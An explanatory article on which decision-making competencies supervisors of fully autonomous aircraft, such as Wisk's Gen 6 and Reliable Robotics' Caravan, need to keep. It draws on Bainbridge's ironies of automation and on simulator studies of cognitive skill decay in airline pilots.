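# Which competencies a supervisor of a fully autonomous aircraft must keep when there is no manual flying role

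## What a supervisor without flight controls decides

Some uncrewed aircraft fly themselves from take-off to landing, and nobody can fly them by hand. A supervisor still oversees each flight from a workstation on the ground, sometimes looking after several aircraft at once. The supervisor has no stick, pedals or throttle and instead issues high-level commands, each of which sets a goal (divert to another site, hold, return, land, go around, terminate the flight) and leaves the flying to the aircraft.

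Supervising a fully autonomous aircraft differs from the remote piloting used for military drones, in which a pilot on the ground moves the aircraft's controls over a radio link. Because the supervisor has no flight controls, aviation's long-standing worry that pilots who rely on the autopilot lose their manual flying skills doesn't apply. But the supervisor still has to make decisions, sometimes quickly, and gets little practice if the aircraft rarely needs help.

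### Two projects and how far they have got

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, has fitted its own automation to the Cessna 208B Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, for cargo flights. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company and the city of Albuquerque flew the aircraft at the city's main airport in mid-October 2026 under a federal pilot programme. A subsidiary plans autonomous cargo flights from there to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) says the three-year programme could allow commercial services such as regional cargo before certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard in October. Reliable had already flown a Caravan with nobody aboard in 2023.

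The air taxi example is Wisk Aero's Gen 6, a four-passenger electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Archer Aviation, another air taxi developer, completed its purchase of Wisk from Boeing on December 1, 2026, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026). The Gen 6 first flew in December 2025, and a second prototype has been flying since May 2026. Wisk opened a test landing pad at Hollister, California, in October 2026. The test phases planned there run into early 2028, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026), so passenger service is some way off.

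Wisk's business case depends on one supervisor overseeing three aircraft. Wisk and NASA simulated that ratio in controlled airspace, as AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) reported in July. Air traffic controllers spoke directly to the supervisors during routine flights and contingencies while Wisk recorded response times, situational awareness and workload. Wisk did not say when it might move from simulation to real flights.

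### What the supervisor sees and can command

Boeing and Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023) is the fullest public description of the job. It sets out a plan for roughly 2028 to 2032, some of which may change. It splits the work of flying into three layers. The aircraft alone handles stability and basic control, and no human can intervene. In contingencies and emergencies, the automation selects from a fixed set of responses, and a human may intervene. In ordinary navigation, a human starts and supervises a predictable sequence that follows defined routes.

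The supervisor's workstation shows each aircraft's position, speed and state of health, the actual winds it meets, its energy reserves, surrounding traffic, weather and reservations at landing sites. Before departure, a fleet manager prepares a plan with the route, predicted energy use and alternative landing sites. The supervisor accepts or rejects the plan, and a supervisor who accepts it becomes responsible for the safety of that flight and has final authority over changes. During the flight, the supervisor can pick another route from a stored database or approve a revised plan. If air traffic control asks for a more immediate change, the supervisor can set a heading and an altitude, much as a pilot does on an autopilot panel.

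Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* gives a shorter list of decisions for what the company calls a multi-vehicle supervisor: send the aircraft to an alternate site, redirect it on air traffic control's instructions, or order an immediate precautionary landing. Reliable calls its supervisor a remote pilot, but the controls are similar. Fortune (2020) reported that the company's chief executive, Robert Rose, described a button that tells the aircraft to complete a take-off sequence, and in AOPA's *Flying without a pilot* he spoke of "a menu of options".

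The aircraft does a great deal without any of these commands. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that another company's converted Caravan covered 3,199 miles with no control inputs from the safety pilot on board. In Boeing's plan, the aircraft carries out collision-avoidance manoeuvres without needing approval. When something fails, such as satellite positioning, a motor or a battery, the aircraft follows its contingency logic, the preprogrammed rules for choosing what to do. The supervisor is told what the aircraft is doing and can override it, so the decision is very often whether to leave the automation alone.

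Lovegren, a Wisk executive, explained this design to Aviation Week by saying that people are poor at going from a relaxed state to intense activity, and that Wisk does not want a supervisor "suddenly being a fighter pilot" in an emergency. An automatic landing therefore does not wait for a human response. That seems right for reaction time, but it does not ensure a good landing site. Rose, whose company builds a comparable system, has argued that people should stay involved partly because the best place to land keeps changing.

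Flight termination is the most drastic high-level command. It ends the flight at once, for example by cutting the engine, even if that destroys the aircraft. It makes sense only when nobody is aboard. Wisk does not include it among its examples. For an air taxi, the nearest equivalent is an immediate precautionary landing.

All of this requires a working radio or satellite connection between supervisor and aircraft. Boeing's plan sets out what happens when that connection breaks, which is called lost link. The aircraft tries to regain the link. If it cannot, it switches its transponder (the device that identifies it on controllers' screens) to code 7400 and continues along the route that air traffic control last cleared. The supervisor contacts air traffic control by some other means, checks that the code is showing and reports that the aircraft is following its lost-link procedure. Managers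 of landing sites along the route also need to know, in case the aircraft has to land there.

The supervisor cannot override anything during this time. To tell the controller what the aircraft will do next, the supervisor must already know the contingency logic and the plan accepted before departure. A supervisor who approved a plan with a poor alternate site cannot correct it now.

### Four competencies

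A competency is the knowledge, skill and judgement a person needs to do a task to a set standard under stated conditions. Four competencies cover most of the supervisor's remaining job.

- **Systems knowledge** is understanding how the aircraft's automation senses, decides and fails, including its contingency logic.
- **Airspace awareness** is knowing what surrounds the aircraft now and soon: traffic, obstacles, weather, restrictions and landing sites.
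- **Contingency decision-making** is choosing and timing a command when the flight departs from plan, including the choice to leave the automation alone.
- **Judgement** is weighing one risk against another where no rule or calculation ranks them.

The last two overlap. Roughly, a supervisor uses judgement to rank the outcomes and contingency decision-making to turn that ranking into a specific command at the right moment. A supervisor may be good at only one of these, for example knowing that the farther site is safer but giving the order too late. The table shows what each competency contributes to three commands.

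| Competency | Divert | Hold | Flight termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems knowledge | Which wind and energy figures lie behind the estimated range | What a minute of holding costs, and when the aircraft will leave the hold by itself | What the command shuts off, and whether a milder command would still work |
| Airspace awareness | Weather, traffic and free landing space at the new site on arrival | Traffic or weather moving towards the holding area | Who and what lies under the aircraft's probable path down |
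| Contingency decision-making | Committing to a site while the aircraft can still reach it | Fixing in advance when the hold ends and what comes next | Acting while the ground below is still clear |
| Judgement | Whether a poor site nearby beats a good one farther off | Whether more information is worth the energy spent waiting for it | Whether the certain loss of an aircraft beats an uncertain danger to people |

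*The Training of Operators in Single Pilot Operations* (Schmid and Stanton, 2019) lists four types of unsafe control action, taken from Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis. The controller fails to give a needed command, gives an unsafe one, gives one too early or too late, or applies one for too short or too long a time. These types fit the supervisor's commands well. A hold is usually harmless at first but becomes dangerous if it lasts too long. A diversion is risky mainly because it can be commanded too early or too late. Termination over a crowd is unsafe at any moment. A supervisor who does nothing while an aircraft descends by itself towards an occupied pad has failed to give a needed command. This kind of error, made without touching the workstation, is presumably the hardest of the four to train against.

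### Why thinking skills need use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument for expecting such competencies to weaken. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. Manual skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, so a rusty operator who takes over may make the process swing back and forth around its target. That problem doesn't arise for a supervisor without controls, but Bainbridge held that diagnosing a fault and working out a response also depend on practice, and this part of the argument still applies.

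The first of the argument's two main parts concerns long-term knowledge. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, which Bainbridge contrasts with a school subject someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. The knowledge an operator needs to devise a strategy for an unusual situation develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises provides neither. Students will probably not understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into, and they will not remember much, because nothing in the task prompts them to recall it.

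The second part concerns what Bainbridge called working storage, the operator's running picture of the process. It consists of predictions and half-made decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act suddenly after a long stretch of only watching has very little of this picture to act on.

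Bainbridge also thought that watching alone was not a realistic job. Even a highly motivated person cannot attend to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour, so alarms have to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If designers install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the operator also cannot check in real time that it is making them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

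*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper that relies on other people's experiments. It gives reasons to expect thinking skills to fade but does not measure how fast or how far. Later simulator studies of airline pilots took up that question. The paper also assumes that the operator can take over by hand. Removing that option makes the job easier in one way, because the aircraft stays stable whatever the supervisor does. It also makes the job harder, because a pilot at the controls can explore the problem through small corrections, whereas a supervisor may get only one diversion and has to choose it from a screen.

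Wisk says the aircraft handles the frequent and time-sensitive tasks, which frees the human for "the more complex, low-frequency tasks". If Bainbridge is right, the low frequency is a problem because the supervisor gets too little practice. A supervisor of three aircraft perhaps meets three times as many contingencies as a pilot of one, which gives some practice. But Boeing's plan limits this, because the planned routes keep air traffic control's interventions infrequent, and other staff and software prepare most changes of plan before the supervisor approves them. The supervisor also gets little feedback, since someone who diverts an aircraft away from a doubtful landing site does not usually find out whether the landing there would have gone well.

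### Skill that fades and skill that never formed

A supervisor may lack a competency because of skill decay, which is the loss of a skill through lack of use, or non-acquisition, which means never having learned it. The two may look identical when something goes wrong, but a former pilot whose sense of wind and range has decayed needs a refresher and can measure the loss against an earlier standard. Because a newcomer has no earlier standard, repeating their recurrent test each year would show a steady score and would not reveal the gap unless the test happened to cover it.

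Bainbridge wrote when former manual operators were monitoring automated plants, and reported some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Autonomous aircraft are at a similar point, and their future supervisors may well never have flown anything. Wisk has tested its supervisor's workstation with both pilots and non-pilots, and hopes to open the job to people whom medical rules keep out of the cockpit, including wheelchair users. It has not decided whether supervisors should have a background as a commercial pilot, an air traffic controller, or both, and the FAA will make the final decision. A proposed US rule for drones would create a comparable post, the flight coordinator.

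Supervisors without flying experience will not necessarily be worse at the job. Much of what a pilot learns is handling, which a supervisor does not need, and an air traffic controller or flight dispatcher might have better airspace awareness than many pilots. Wisk withheld the specific findings of its trials, so they cannot settle the question. It seems clear, though, that people without flying experience have to learn elsewhere what pilots pick up incidentally.

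Airline pilots learn many of these competencies from a more experienced colleague in the next seat. Schmid and Stanton, who studied airliners with one pilot aboard and support from the ground, noted that this apprenticeship would end in its present form, and that nobody knew what training, or how much, a remote co-pilot would need. The remedy they found most support for was job rotation, in which the same people alternate between the cockpit and the ground to keep both sets of skills fresh. Supervisors of a fully autonomous fleet could not rotate in this way because the fleet has no cockpit jobs.

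*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) extends Bainbridge's point to users of AI software in general. People come to understand a system by acting on it and seeing the results. The less hands-on they are, the more likely they are to understand both the system and its subject only shallowly. Sellen and Horvitz raised this as a concern, not an experimental result, but it describes non-acquisition fairly exactly. A supervisor could approve hundreds of uneventful plans and learn mainly what an approved plan looks like.

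### An invented diversion

In this invented example, which involves neither company's aircraft, an autonomous aircraft is cruising at 120 knots when its destination closes. It has 48 minutes of energy left and must land with 20 minutes in reserve, so it has 28 minutes to reach another site. Two sites are open. Site A is 44 nautical miles away into a 20-knot headwind. Site B is 62 nautical miles away in the opposite direction, with a 20-knot tailwind. Flight time in minutes is distance divided by ground speed, times 60.

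| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 44 nautical miles | 62 nautical miles |
| Ground speed | 120 − 20 = 100 knots | 120 + 20 = 140 knots |
| Flight time | 26.4 minutes | 26.6 minutes |
| Energy left on landing | 21.6 minutes | 21.4 minutes |
| Energy left after a two-minute hold | 19.6 minutes | 19.4 minutes |

The software proposes Site B. Site A is 18 miles closer, so a supervisor who considered only distance would be inclined to overrule the software. In still air the supervisor would be right, because A would take 22 minutes and B would take 31, which is beyond the limit. The two flight times are nearly equal only because of the wind, and the supervisor needs airspace awareness to notice this.

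With the same competency, the supervisor knows to ask about the wind next. To reach A within 28 minutes, the aircraft needs a ground speed of about 94 knots, so the headwind can be no more than nearly 26 knots. To reach B in that time, it needs about 133 knots, so the tailwind must be at least 13 knots. If the wind strengthens by 6 knots, the aircraft can no longer reach A in time, and B improves to 22.5 minutes in hand. If the wind weakens by 8 knots, it can no longer reach B in time, and A improves to 23.6 minutes. These changes matter far more than the ten-second difference in flight time between the sites.

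The supervisor needs systems knowledge to interpret the 48-minute figure. They have to know whether it assumes cruising flight, whether it allows for the landing, and whether the software calculated it from the forecast wind or from the wind the aircraft is now meeting. The answers also affect the hold. According to Boeing's plan, electric air taxis have limited capacity for hovering. If hovering drew twice the power of cruising, one minute of it would use as much energy as two minutes of circling.

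If the supervisor asks the aircraft to hold while checking these points, contingency decision-making includes knowing how long the hold can last. After about 86 seconds B is no longer available within the reserve, and after 96 seconds neither is A. A two-minute hold would therefore rule out both, even though it sounds cautious. If the supervisor also has two other aircraft and wants to hand them to a colleague first, as Boeing's procedures would allow, the handover uses some of the same minute and a half. The operators Bainbridge described wanted at least fifteen minutes to get the feel of a plant. A supervisor who had already been keeping track of wind and alternates on this flight could probably decide in time, but one who was looking at another aircraft when the destination closed might not.

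Both sites satisfy the rule, so the supervisor cannot choose between them by arithmetic alone. Perhaps A has a single pad and B has four, or B lies beyond a line of showers. The supervisor has to judge which of these differences matters more, and whether to accept a slightly thinner margin for a better-equipped site.

To check the software's proposal, the supervisor needs to know which wind data it used, what the energy figure includes, whether Site B will have a free pad in 27 minutes, and what the aircraft will do if the link fails on the way. It would also help to see why the software rejected Site A. The supervisor does not need to repeat the whole calculation, which the computer will do faster and more accurately. Bainbridge argued that if people are to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if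 that is less efficient. If the workstation showed only "Divert to B: accept or reject", the supervisor would have to trust the software or guess, with about a minute and a half to decide.

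## Which thinking skills fade: simulator studies of airline pilots

Fully autonomous aircraft are too new for long-term studies of their supervisors. The most similar group with a long history is airline pilots, who enter a route into a computer before departure and then spend much of the flight monitoring the aircraft. Because these pilots still have flight controls, researchers can switch off the automation in a simulator and test the pilots without it. Bainbridge expected thinking skills to weaken along with hand control. The simulator studies suggest that thinking skills fade more easily than hand control, though some thinking skills fade more than others.

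### Hand control and navigation

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups to fly on instruments in a simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both after four months without flying. The trainees could still control the aircraft nearly as well as before, but they had forgotten a good deal of the procedures, the set sequences of steps that instrument flying requires. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) drew from this result the general rule that hand control, once learned well, needs only occasional practice, whereas thinking skills need frequent practice however well they were learned. US rules follow a similar pattern. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly in visual conditions without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

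Working airline pilots fly regularly, but they are inactive in another sense because automation does much of the work. Casner, a NASA psychologist, and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. In a simulator, each pilot flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (the climb away from an abandoned landing) at Memphis, where most of them had never flown. A second 747 pilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

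To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots follow a route stored in the flight computer. The pilots flew some runs on autopilot, some by hand with a display showing which way to turn, and some by hand using only the basic instruments. During the arrival, pilots flying by hand left their course on 1 of 96 assignments. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots on 18 of 96, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, and the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 10 of 96, compared with 1 of 48. None of these differences was statistically significant. The missed approach was harder, and pilots were off the assigned speed on 14 of 64 assignments. Casner and colleagues described these skills as largely intact but rusty. That seems fair, since only two of the 16 pilots ever flew without any of these aids to stay in practice.

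Other researchers have been less reassuring about hand flying. *Flying the Needles* tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots and found that those on long-haul fleets, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately. Recent practice predicted performance much better than time since flight school did. The Flight Safety Foundation has described a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, all below the standard for a US airline licence, although the pilots believed they were still highly skilled. This dispute over hand flying doesn't matter for a supervisor who has no flight controls. The relevant finding for that role is that the 747 pilots' thinking was worse than their hand control.

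The flight computer normally holds the whole route, shows the aircraft's position on a map and moves from one waypoint to the next automatically. Casner and colleagues took the computer away and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, tuning each beacon and setting each new course themselves. All 16 had learned this thoroughly early in their careers, but none still practised it. Only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error.

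The old equipment was not the main source of error. Fifteen pilots tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen found their way to it. After that, seven misjudged the location of the point at which they had to abandon the approach, usually by two or three nautical miles. Six did not fly the published heading afterwards, four never set the course for the final approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four pilots read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots no longer regularly looked at the chart, worked out where they were and decided what had to happen next. Without these habits, a pilot has little of the up-to-date picture of the flight that Bainbridge called working storage.

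The study had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. It also had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without flight computers. Some of the 16 may never have been very good at navigating by beacon, but they had all once passed tests in it, and a pilot who reads out an altitude and then stays thousands of feet above it was probably better at this in the past.

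### Noticing a fault and diagnosing it

The same 16 pilots then faced three instrument failures. The 747 normally warns the crew when an instrument fails, but the researchers had secretly disabled those warnings. In one failure the pilot's own altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, and in another the pilot's heading indicator pointed the wrong way. In both cases, another instrument in the cockpit still showed the correct reading. In the remaining failure, a blocked air sensor made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong.

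| Number of pilots, out of 16 | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Suffered the consequence | 12 left their assigned altitude | 6 left their assigned heading | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they differed in what they did next. When the problem was with the altimeter or the heading indicator, about a third never checked the instrument that would have shown them what was wrong. All five who didn't check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude. So did seven of the 11 who did check, which suggests that many of them looked too late or were slow to act on what they saw. The simulator sounded an alert once a pilot had strayed 300 feet, and some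 pilots may have diagnosed the problem only after hearing it.

In the airspeed failure, pilots had more trouble handling the fault than diagnosing it. Fifteen of the 16 diagnosed it, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. At the first warning, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots had at most two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between four and 13. A pilot may therefore understand a fault and still handle it badly, just as a supervisor may have good systems knowledge but poor contingency decision-making.

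Designers of autonomous aircraft put a lot of effort into alerts, which help supervisors notice problems, but the pilots in the table were already good at noticing them. After an alert such as "position data unreliable", the supervisor has to find out which other position source is still reliable and decide whether the aircraft's own response is good enough.

Seven of the pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspected that such training repeats a few familiar faults and does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. With groups this small, however, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

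### Wandering attention

About every two minutes during the simulator sessions, an experimenter asked the pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally (such as planning ahead), or something unrelated to the flight. Unrelated thoughts made up 20% of the answers with the autopilot on, 11.7% when pilots steered by hand with guidance, and 6.9% when they flew from the basic instruments. Taking away the flight computer also cut unrelated thoughts, from 20% to 5%.

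These thoughts did not measurably harm hand flying, but pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of .56. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) They also got more stall warnings when the airspeed reading was false, with a correlation of .76. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that goes with mind-wandering, which is about 30% for navigation errors and nearly 60% for stall warnings.

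Both figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 people. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about .1 to .8 for the navigation result and about .4 to .9 for the stall warnings. Casner and colleagues reported a correlation for only one of the three instrument failures, so the .76 is presumably the most striking of several they could have found.

The cause of these correlations is less certain. Casner and colleagues favored the explanation that automation gives pilots spare time, and those who use it to follow the flight stay in practice while those who think about other things gradually lose the skill. A simpler explanation is that distracted people make mistakes, whatever their underlying skill. That could account for the navigation errors, but it works less well for the stall warnings. The experimenters didn't ask pilots about their thoughts during the failures, so the .76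 correlation is between mind-wandering over the whole session and difficulties in an emergency that would have had anyone's full attention. A third factor, such as fatigue or weaker general ability, could also produce both the mind-wandering and the difficulties. Only a study that followed the same pilots for years could show that wandering thoughts cause the loss of skill.

Werfelman (2015) noted in *Use It or Lose It* that a companion study from the same sessions found pilots' minds wandering during uneventful periods, although designers had meant the automation to give them more time to think ahead. Casner told Inside Science that "the more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets". A fully autonomous aircraft is close to the extreme case, because the supervisor can't turn the automation down to stay alert. Giving the supervisor three aircraft may help by leaving fewer idle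 moments, but the supervisor may then follow none of the flights closely enough to stay in practice. We can't tell from the 747 study which effect would be stronger.

### What pilots lose during months away

The 747 pilots were all flying regularly, but *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) examined pilots who had stopped. The study, which the aerospace company Honeywell carried out for the FAA, compared eight pilots who met the airline rules for recent experience, eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight who had last flown 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew a simulated Airbus A320 and half a simulated Boeing 737. Five months later, eleven of the pilots who had stopped flying repeated the exercise with small changes.

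Every pilot completed one flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles, divided into seven scenarios: reviewing the flight plan, preparing the cockpit, taking off, answering a controller's request for a faster climb, entering a hold, descending under a speed restriction, and landing. After each scenario, a researcher asked what the pilot had been thinking and why. The team then searched the answers, video and flight data for six skills: collection (seeking out information), integration (combining information), estimation (working out a value without measuring it), prediction, planning and communication.

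In the study by Lubold and colleagues, collection, integration and estimation seemed to suffer most, while prediction, planning and communication held up better. The researchers had expected estimation, prediction and planning to be the most fragile because they take conscious effort, and had thought that collection and integration might last because experienced pilots do them almost automatically. Pilots' knowledge was weakest on the automation itself, including what the flight computer and autopilot do, how their modes interact, and where to find things. Pilots kept their general knowledge of how aircraft perform and their local knowledge of the two airports.

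Pilots who had been away often knew exactly what information they wanted, such as the predicted fuel on arrival, but could not remember which page of the computer showed it. Three of those away longest took off without switching on the display that guides their steering, and two of the three needed ten to fifteen seconds to realise what was wrong and then could not find the switch. One of them, in an A320, could not work out which automatic mode the aircraft was in, and sensibly disengaged the automation and flew by hand. A supervisor who gets equally confused about an autonomous aircraft cannot fly it by hand, so systems knowledge is more important for the supervisor than it was for this pilot.

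The climb request tested estimation. A controller asked the pilots to climb from 28,000 to 32,000 feet within two minutes, which requires a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute. Pilots who had been away for 12 to 24 months took five to eight seconds longer to respond. Some pilots correctly worked out that their current climb rate was too low, but declined the request because they could not remember how far they could safely reduce speed to climb faster.

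At the follow-up, the controller asked for a climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet within three minutes. Four pilots who had agreed to the earlier request now refused, saying they did not want to do the arithmetic. Lubold and colleagues counted three of the five who agreed as having calculated the rate wrongly, and took this as support for a decline in estimation. But their worked answer of 1,666 feet per minute is based on a climb of 5,000 feet. The climb they describe is 6,000 feet, which requires 2,000 feet per minute. If they marked the pilots against the printed figure, they would have counted a correct answer as wrong. Perhaps the report misprints the starting altitude. Until this is resolved, the three errors are poor evidence, and the case for fading estimation depends on the slower responses, the refusals, and a few pilots who had forgotten their rules of thumb for fuel.

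The pilots made the most errors on the hold, but it showed the least evidence of decay. When they entered the hold, the computer filled in a course that did not match the published chart, and they had to correct that course. Twelve of the 24 pilots ended up with a wrong hold: three of the eight current pilots, six of the eight away for 6 to 12 months, and three of the eight away longest. Time away clearly does not explain this pattern. All 24 looked at the hold on the map display and appeared satisfied with it, and three discovered their mistake only when the researcher asked afterwards how they had checked it.

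A supervisor does something very similar when approving a plan the software has prepared. The plan appears on a map with a plausible shape, and the supervisor must decide whether to check it against anything else. Current airline pilots with thousands of hours often did not check, so recent experience alone will not ensure that supervisors do. At the follow-up, four of the six returning pilots who had made the error got the hold right. They presumably remembered the earlier session, including the questions about it.

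#### How much weight the numbers can bear

Lubold and colleagues reported effect sizes only for how long pilots took on certain tasks and how hard they felt they were working. They used partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a result that is associated with group membership, and treated 0.01 as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large.

| Measure | A320 | Boeing 737 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review the flight plan | 0.16, not significant | 0.29, not significant |
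| Time to brief the crew | 0.26, not significant | 0.84, significant |
| Time to prepare the cockpit | none given, not significant | 0.79, significant |
| Reported workload | 0.02, not significant | 0.01, not significant |

The two significant results are very large. On the 737, pilots who had been away needed about nine minutes more to prepare the cockpit and brief the crew. But the 737 pilots away longest were also more than 16 years older on average than the current ones (64.8 versus 48.3), so the study cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of absence. On the A320, where the age gap was about eight years, the differences were not significant.

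Three of the other values also count as large on this scale, but they mean little because each comparison involved only 12 pilots, four to a group. With so few people, a couple of slow individuals can produce a large effect size by chance. Lubold and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 32 pilots for a reasonable chance of detecting the effect they were looking for, and said the statistics were secondary to their observations and the pilots' comments.

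The ranking of the six skills isn't based on effect sizes. The study describes planning and prediction as sturdier because the researchers saw no clear difference between the groups, which is weak evidence with eight pilots in each. The lack of a clear difference also doesn't mean that everybody planned well. During the descent, 13 of the 24 pilots waited for a message from the aircraft before using the speed brakes again, while 11 acted earlier, and both kinds of pilot appeared in every group. The study also left out system failures, so it didn't test the diagnosing that gave the 747 pilots trouble.

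Some of the pilots who had been away did not realise how much skill they had lost. One, absent for 12 to 24 months, said they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". Supervisors could make the same mistake if they judge their readiness by how familiar the workstation feels.

### Whether using the software counts as practice

A supervisor works with planning software every day. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, a master's thesis supervised by Michael Dorneich at Iowa State University, tested whether reading such software's answers is enough to maintain a person's own sense of distance, wind and fuel. The participants had never planned a flight before.

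Volz first interviewed six pilots, who thought calculation and estimation were the planning skills most likely to fade. They did not mind letting a computer do exact sums, but they wanted their own rough estimate to compare with the result. They also believed that people learn to judge whether an answer is reasonable by doing sums by hand, at least for a while. If they are right, practising calculation would help supervisors judge a computer's answers, even though they will never need to do the calculations themselves.

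Volz taught students to use an E6-B, a circular slide rule that pilots use to work out heading, ground speed, distance and fuel. Each student trained until they got a perfect score on a practice test. The students then completed five trials, two weeks apart. All of them used the slide rule in the first and last trials. In the middle three, one group kept using it, one group used a tablet program that gave the answers automatically, and one group alternated between the two. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished.

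| Group | Students | Correct in first trial | Correct in last trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule throughout | 18 | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Alternating | 12 | 83% | 47% | −36 points |
| Tablet in the middle three trials | 16 | 77% | 37% | −40 points |

The tablet group lost twice as much as the slide-rule group, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = .045). The alternating group did not differ significantly from either. The tablet group also found the last trial 1.3 points harder than the first on a 20-point workload scale, whereas the slide-rule group found it slightly easier. The tablet group seemed to take longer over the last trial too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

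Volz concluded that using the automated tool did not provide enough practice to preserve the skill. The results support this, but they do not show that the tool did any harm. By the last trial, the tablet group had gone eight weeks without using a slide rule, compared with two weeks for the slide-rule group. Volz had no group that went eight weeks without any practice, and such a group might have forgotten just as much. A supervisor who only reads the software's answers cannot expect to stay good at checking them, whether the software erodes the skill or simply fails to exercise it.

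The slide-rule group's score fell between the first trial and the second and then levelled off, so practice every two weeks maintained the skill but did not restore it. The students probably did not improve because they never found out which answers were wrong, feedback that Bainbridge thought essential.

### How far the results carry over to supervisors

The three modern studies tested 86 people in total, none of whom was supervising an autonomous aircraft. Some of the skills they measured, such as navigating by radio beacon and using a slide rule, are ones a supervisor will never need, so their loss does not matter. The results apply to supervisors only where the job requires the thinking behind the task, such as knowing what the flight should do next or noticing that a fuel figure cannot be right.

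All 40 pilots had learned to fly by hand before automation took over much of their work. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings assume this early mastery and might not hold if airlines changed how they train pilots. Many supervisors may start the job without having mastered manual flying, and Volz's students are a better guide to them. Immediately after a perfect practice test, the students answered only 70% to 83% of the questions in the first trial correctly. Some of the apparent skill decay over the following weeks probably occurred because they had never learned the method securely. An employer who puts supervisors to work as soon as they pass their training should expect similar results.

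Months away from flying also differ from months of watching an aircraft fly itself. The pilots in the Honeywell study forgot where to find information because they had stopped using the displays. A supervisor who sits at the workstation every day will not forget the pages that come up on every flight, and is in this respect more like the 747 pilots, who were in the cockpit almost every week. But a supervisor can work every day and still go a long time without handling a lost link, a closed destination or a flight termination. For these rare events, the supervisor resembles a pilot returning after a year's absence. An employer would miss this problem if it recorded only when supervisors last worked a shift, and not when they last dealt with each kind of contingency.

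Pilots in the simulators also had someone beside them. The three who discovered their mistakes in the hold said that on a real flight they would expect the other pilot to catch such an error. Under Boeing's plan, the supervisor has colleagues, such as the fleet manager, but none of them watches the same screen for the whole flight as a co-pilot does.

With these limits in mind, each of the fragile skills belongs mainly to one of the supervisor's four competencies.

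| Skill that looked fragile | Evidence | Competency | Where a supervisor would need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the automation's modes and where it shows information | Lubold and colleagues | Systems knowledge | Telling whether the aircraft is holding by command or by its own contingency logic |
| Cross-checking and diagnosing a false reading | Casner and colleagues | Systems knowledge | Deciding which of two conflicting position reports to believe |
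| Keeping track of position and of what comes next | Casner and colleagues | Airspace awareness | Telling a controller where an aircraft with a lost link will turn |
| Collecting and integrating information | Lubold and colleagues | Airspace awareness | Combining weather, traffic and free landing space into one picture of an alternate site |
| Calculating and estimating | Volz; Lubold and colleagues | Contingency decision-making | Working out how long a hold can last before a site is out of reach |
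| Remembering the steps of a procedure | Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer | Contingency decision-making | Carrying out a rarely used command in the right order |

The evidence of fading is strongest for systems knowledge, because the 747 pilots and the Honeywell pilots both had trouble with it in quite different tests. It is weaker for estimating, because the arithmetic in the follow-up is doubtful and Volz's students were beginners.

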